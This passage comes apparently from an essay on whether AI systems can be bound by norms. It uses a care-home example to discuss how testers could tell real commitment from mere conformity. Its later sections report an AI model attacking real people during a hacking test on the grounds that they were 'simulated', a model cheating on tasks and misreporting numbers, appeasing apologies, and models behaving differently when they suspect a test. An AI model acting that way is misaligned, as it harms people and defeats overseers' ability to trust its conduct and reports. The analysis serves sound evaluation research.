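Another sceptical argument starts from what people do when they make claims. An assistant who says that the nurse has approved an extra painkiller commits herself to the truth of that claim. Her colleagues may ask how she knows, and if she has no answer, she wasn't entitled to say it. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, argues that language models stand outside this practice. They conform to regularities in how people talk, but he doesn't think this amounts to following rules.

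Sambrotta draws on an argument from the philosophers Ludwig Wittgenstein and Robert Brandom that any record of behaviour fits more than one rule. An assistant who has knocked on forty bedroom doors may be following the rule "knock before entering a bedroom", but her record also fits "knock on the first forty doors". The record alone can't show whether walking straight through the next door would be a mistake. Sambrotta concludes that a model only simulates making a claim, and he proposes calling its output "degenerate speech acts".

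This problem also applies to people. As with Hart's chess players, how someone responds to criticism after breaking a rule is better evidence.

Sambrotta also claims that models lack the standing that commitment and entitlement bring, however sophisticated their behaviour. Part of that standing comes from other people, as with any criterion based on community acceptance. A care home could require an AI system to defend its recommendations, and narrow its role whenever its defences were bad. The staff would then be treating it as answerable for what it says. Whether it deserved that treatment would depend on how well it defended its recommendations over time, which the staff could record.

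### Whether people complete patterns too

Both arguments contrast completing patterns with being bound by norms. Leibo and colleagues question that contrast in their theory of appropriateness. An early version appeared in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), and they revised it in 2026. They model people as having something like a language model in their brains that produces an answer to the question "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?"

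On this theory, an assistant who knocks while carrying a pile of towels has completed a familiar pattern without weighing any reasons. Leibo and colleagues think this explains why people usually follow norms automatically, and why they can enforce a norm consistently while struggling to say what justifies it. Rules that people can state, such as laws, work differently because people deliberately attend to them. But on this theory, even giving reasons is a norm. Communities teach and enforce their own standards of justification, which is why some academic disciplines prefer logical argument and others prefer narrative.

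If the theory is right, the fact that a model completes patterns doesn't show that it isn't bound by norms. But the case for the theory rests on comparing it with other theories, not on direct evidence about brains. Leibo and colleagues argue that it explains the main features of human norms as well as rational-choice theories do, with fewer assumptions. Rational-choice theories require researchers to specify in advance how much each outcome is worth to each person, and small changes in those numbers can alter the results.

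The theory also leaves out much that matters here. It starts with adults who have already absorbed a culture, so it doesn't explain how children become participants. It mainly concerns strangers, and Leibo and colleagues suggest that other theories may better suit friends and co-workers, such as two assistants lifting a resident together. A phone keyboard that suggests the next word also completes patterns without taking part in anything, so completing patterns isn't enough to make something a participant. Counting language models as participants therefore requires a further argument, even though the theory removes one reason for excluding them.

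### Responding to norms and owning them

In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton thinks people disagree about models largely because each theory of meaning has its own requirements for counting as a speaker. Followers of the philosopher Paul Grice, for instance, require a speaker to intend the listener to recognise the speaker's intention. By that standard, a two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie isn't speaking either. Leighton would rather ask in what sense a model takes part, and for what purpose the answer matters.

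Leighton distinguishes norm-sensitivity from norm-responsibility. A norm-sensitive system notices when something has gone wrong and adjusts. For example, if a user asks what Paris is known for and then explains that she meant Paris, Texas, a model changes its answer. A norm-responsible agent also recognises its statements as its own commitments and answers for them. Leighton thinks current models are only norm-sensitive. A model that calls Sydney the capital of Australia apologises when corrected, but it might make the same mistake in a new conversation.

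That example is weak evidence, because the new conversation doesn't contain the correction. A person who had lost her memory of being corrected would also repeat the mistake, however much she cared about getting it right. A fair test would let the system keep a record. Leighton replies that retrieving an old statement isn't the same as owning it. To own its reasoning, a system would have to identify that reasoning as its own, let it constrain what the system does later, and take responsibility for resolving contradictions.

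A tester could look for all three. Suppose an AI system in the care home rules on requests for late visits. The tester shows it two old rulings that conflict with the one it is about to give, one of its own and one by a system it replaced. An agent that takes responsibility for its rulings should explain why its earlier case was different or withdraw that ruling, but it can disagree with its predecessor's ruling without doing either. A model may have learned to imitate this from text in which people defend their own decisions, so the tester should also check weeks later whether a ruling it withdrew still influences its decisions.

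Leighton is less clear about whether passing would change his mind. He says his analysis concerns current systems, but also that better training won't close the gap, because the difference between a tool and an agent is conceptual. He also asks what purpose Grice's requirement serves, but doesn't ask the same about his own requirement that a responsible agent be self-aware. Self-awareness may matter for deciding whether it makes sense to resent a system, but it matters much less for deciding who pays for damage, since a company can be liable without being self-aware.

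### Commitment under changing conditions

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes a condition for commitment that a tester can check without first finding beliefs or intentions in the system. In his view, a system is committed to a norm if it keeps doing the best it can by that norm as its limitations change, finding another way when the norm becomes harder to keep and doing better when it becomes easier. He calls this capacity meta-reflection. Simple conformity can't serve as the condition, because a committed person sometimes breaks a norm and an uncommitted one may happen to keep it.

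The changes have to affect how hard the norm is to keep. Moving a vegan from Portland to Berlin doesn't test her commitment if both cities are equally vegan-friendly, but leaving her hungry with only meat available is a strong test. One vegan may give in out of politeness, another only when starving, and a third never. Fleig-Goldstein measures the strength of a commitment by comparing the conditions under which each gives in. Suppose one AI system reveals a resident's diagnosis only if the manager orders it to, and another also does so if a caller is in tears. The first system's commitment is stronger, because the second gives in whenever the first does and in one more case. A system that reveals diagnoses only when it is short of time can't be ranked against either.

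A tester can also distinguish a weak commitment from a norm with an exception. Imagine two starving vegans who eat meat. One thinks it is wrong and would stop if she had more willpower. The other would carry on even with more willpower, because his norm allows for emergencies. An AI system might disclose a patient's diagnosis to someone claiming to be from an ambulance crew. The tester could give it more time and a way to verify the claim. If it then refuses even genuine crews, the earlier disclosures were lapses. If it checks and continues to help genuine crews, its norm probably has an exception for emergencies.

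Fleig-Goldstein thinks that current models already have limited commitments. GPT-3 might agree when a user insisted that 3 + 3 is 7, but GPT-4 kept answering 6. He takes this as a sign of commitment to getting things right, but GPT-4 may just have been more certain of its arithmetic. A better test would give a model misleading hints on questions where it is less certain, along with a chance to check its answers.

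His account also counts simple things as committed. He accepts that a toaster would be committed to toasting if it kept toasting when unplugged, fetched its own bread and ordered more when the box was empty. Even a stream that finds its way round obstacles might have a weak commitment to flowing downhill. He replies that commitments come in degrees and that only strong ones make an agent responsible. But a stream and a care assistant differ in more than the strength of their commitments. He begins with the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami's idea that a committed person is prepared to criticise herself or accept criticism. A stream can't do either, so his condition covers persistence better than it covers answering to others.

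Fleig-Goldstein also claims too much certainty for the test. He holds that observing meta-reflection logically guarantees that a limited commitment exists, and that only its extent remains uncertain. But to know that a system did its best, the tester has to know its limitations, and he admits that identifying these is the hardest part. The tester also chooses the goal to measure the system against. An agent that never reveals a diagnosis may be protecting residents' privacy, avoiding complaints or saying as little as possible.

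Even with a perfect test, people would have to decide which failures to tolerate. Fleig-Goldstein describes a driver who misses a new speed limit. If a dangerous overtaking car distracted her, the mistake is excusable. If she was upset about work, she deserves a fine, and if she keeps driving drunk, she should lose her licence. AI systems fail in less familiar ways, such as overlooking information in the middle of a long document. A system that disclosed a diagnosis because it overlooked a privacy instruction on page 40 of 80 doesn't fit any of these cases. Fleig-Goldstein suggests judging such failures mainly by whether the system could reasonably improve.

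### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A system can also conform to a norm by responding to something that merely tends to accompany it. Fleig-Goldstein gives the example of image-recognition systems that agree with people about nearly every picture but can mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign after a change too small for people to see. These systems had agreed with people partly by relying on textures that people don't use.

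To find such cases, a tester should vary the features that matter to the norm separately from those that don't. Suppose an AI system declines to tell a caller a resident's diagnosis. The table compares three possible explanations.

| Request | It protects residents' privacy | It avoids the word "diagnosis" | It refuses every caller |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger asks for the diagnosis | Declines | Declines | Declines |
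| A stranger asks which tablets he takes | Declines | Answers | Declines |
| His own doctor, whose identity it has checked, asks for the diagnosis | Answers | Declines | Declines |
| A stranger asks about visiting hours | Answers | Answers | Declines |

Unlike the original request, the other three requests can distinguish between the explanations. Passing all four wouldn't prove that the system cares about privacy, since other rules could produce the same answers, but each further variation eliminates more of those rules.

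Asking the system for its reasons is quicker but less reliable. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in July 2026 at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body. During a test of hacking skills, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test through software they relied on. The researchers recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

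On a questionnaire, Mythos 5 would have appeared to judge those situations correctly. A tester can still use a system's stated reasons by treating them as predictions. If the system says it withheld a diagnosis because the caller was a stranger, it should share the diagnosis once it has verified that the caller is the resident's doctor. If it still refuses, the reason it gave probably wasn't the one that guided it.

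### Apologies that change nothing

Fleig-Goldstein describes image generators that drew an elephant when a user asked for a room without one. When the user complained, the model would often apologise and produce a "corrected" picture that still had an elephant. Newer models handle this request better but make similar mistakes elsewhere. He considers the failure to correct the error after repeated complaints more serious than the error itself.

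Leighton explains that training makes models more likely to apologise because human raters prefer answers that acknowledge an error. Similarly, dogs can look guilty because they expect a scolding. Fleig-Goldstein cites research in which dogs gave this look even when they had done nothing wrong, although many owners think it shows that a dog knows it has misbehaved.

The same comparison works for AI systems. A tester can vary whether the system broke the norm and whether anyone accuses it:

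| Situation | A system that recognises violations | A system that only appeases |
|---|---|---|
| It broke the norm and someone complains | Admits it and acts differently next time | Apologises |
| It broke the norm and nobody noticed | Reports the violation or puts it right | Says nothing |
| It kept the norm and someone accuses it anyway | Disagrees and explains why | Apologises |

The important figure is the difference between a system's apology rates after true and false accusations. A system that apologises after 98% of true accusations and 95% of false ones hardly distinguishes them, and one that denies every accusation does no better. Fleig-Goldstein also points out that models sometimes respond to a complaint about a serious error with "That's an excellent observation", as if the user had contributed a new idea. A missing apology is therefore hard to interpret too, especially if the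 model then corrects the error.

To test whether the system's conduct has changed, the tester should give it another chance to commit the same violation after the conversation has turned to other topics, in a different form and without a reminder. If the system told a neighbour about one resident's diagnosis, a delivery driver might later ask why another resident has stopped coming to the door. As with the correction about Sydney, a fair test would give the system a record of the original complaint.

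### Systems that suspect a test

All these designs are harder to interpret if the system suspects that a situation is staged. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, from evaluation invariance, behaving the same way whether or not one believes it is a test. In its guidance for its Claude models, Anthropic accepts awareness but asks for invariance.

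Models are now often aware that they might be in a test. In UK AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). At that rate, 500 trials would include only about 20 in which it didn't consider this. Keeping the norm in all 20 would be weak reassurance, because a model that breaks the norm one time in ten has about a 12% chance of doing the same. Those 20 trials may also be unusual in other ways, such as being shorter or less tempting.

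A more useful experiment changes what the system believes and measures the effect. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, another Anthropic model, on a task with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same statement barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

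The result is tentative. It comes from a few days' work on a single task, and peralice chose the line because it had seemed especially revealing in earlier experiments. The line mentions measuring behaviour, so it may simply have reminded the model that behaviour matters, much as broad reminders improved compliance in Zhao and colleagues' household errands. A tester could compare it with a line that asks for honest work without mentioning a test. If only the line about the benchmark reduced cheating, the model would probably be responding to observation.

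The same model shows why testers need to examine the work itself. It appeared not to cheat at all on most tasks in a larger benchmark, and peralice at first assumed that the few cases the automatic graders had flagged were errors. Closer inspection showed that the model had been misreporting the numbers its code used.

Suspecting a test can also make behaviour worse. Fable 5.2 cheated less when told that it was in a benchmark, whereas Mythos 5 often justified attacking people by reasoning that they were simulated. A person who thinks she is being tested may also behave better because someone is watching, or worse because nobody can get hurt. Testers therefore can't correct for suspicion by assuming that systems always behave somewhat worse in real situations than in tests. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it believes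 the situation is simulated. This is sensible because a system that wrongly concludes that people aren't real can harm them.

A system's suspicion that it is being tested distorts tests of compliance more than tests of competence, because an agent that wants to look good can simply choose to comply, while understanding a norm takes ability. In the café that Li and colleagues built, for example, the newcomer knew that it had to find a hidden norm but still had to work out what the norm was. For compliance, records of ordinary work are probably the best evidence. They contain no staged scene for the system to detect, though the tester may have to wait a long time for a real temptation to arise.

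### What evidence from inside a model could add

Testers often check a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but a model may suspect one without writing it down. UK AISI researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that this kind of oversight is getting harder. Many of the properties that let a monitor catch an agent's bad behaviour are weakening, they report, some faster than the researchers had expected.

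Anthropic has therefore looked at models' internal activity. As cheema describes, an investigator with tools for interpreting that activity reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the activity links suspicion of a test to something the model chose to do. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts and Claude Opus 5.5 in 36%. The 43% figure is lower than UK AISI's 96% partly because it counts only suspicion that appears to have influenced a choice. But cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

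If researchers can identify the activity inside a model that goes with suspecting a test, they could weaken it and repeat the trial to check whether the suspicion affects the model's conduct. They should also weaken some unrelated activity by the same amount, because any interference might change behaviour. The same method could help show whether a model behaves well for the wrong reasons. If weakening its response to the word "diagnosis" made it reveal residents' illnesses to strangers, it had probably been relying on the word to decide what to keep private.

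Fleig-Goldstein doubts that researchers will soon be able to read a model's beliefs from its internal activity. He cites work showing that methods for detecting what a model takes to be true can fail when someone adds "not" to a sentence, and that detectors that work on one task often fail on others. His doubts apply most strongly to reading off a complete belief or commitment. Changing a model's internals directly requires a less complete reading, because researchers can judge whether the change worked by what the model does next. Fleig-Goldstein allows such changes as a way of testing commitment.

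Evidence from inside a model still wouldn't satisfy Keshet. Researchers have to interpret the model's activity, just as people interpret a thermometer, so their findings can't show that the activity means anything to the model. By the same reasoning, a scan couldn't show that a nurse's brain activity means anything to her.
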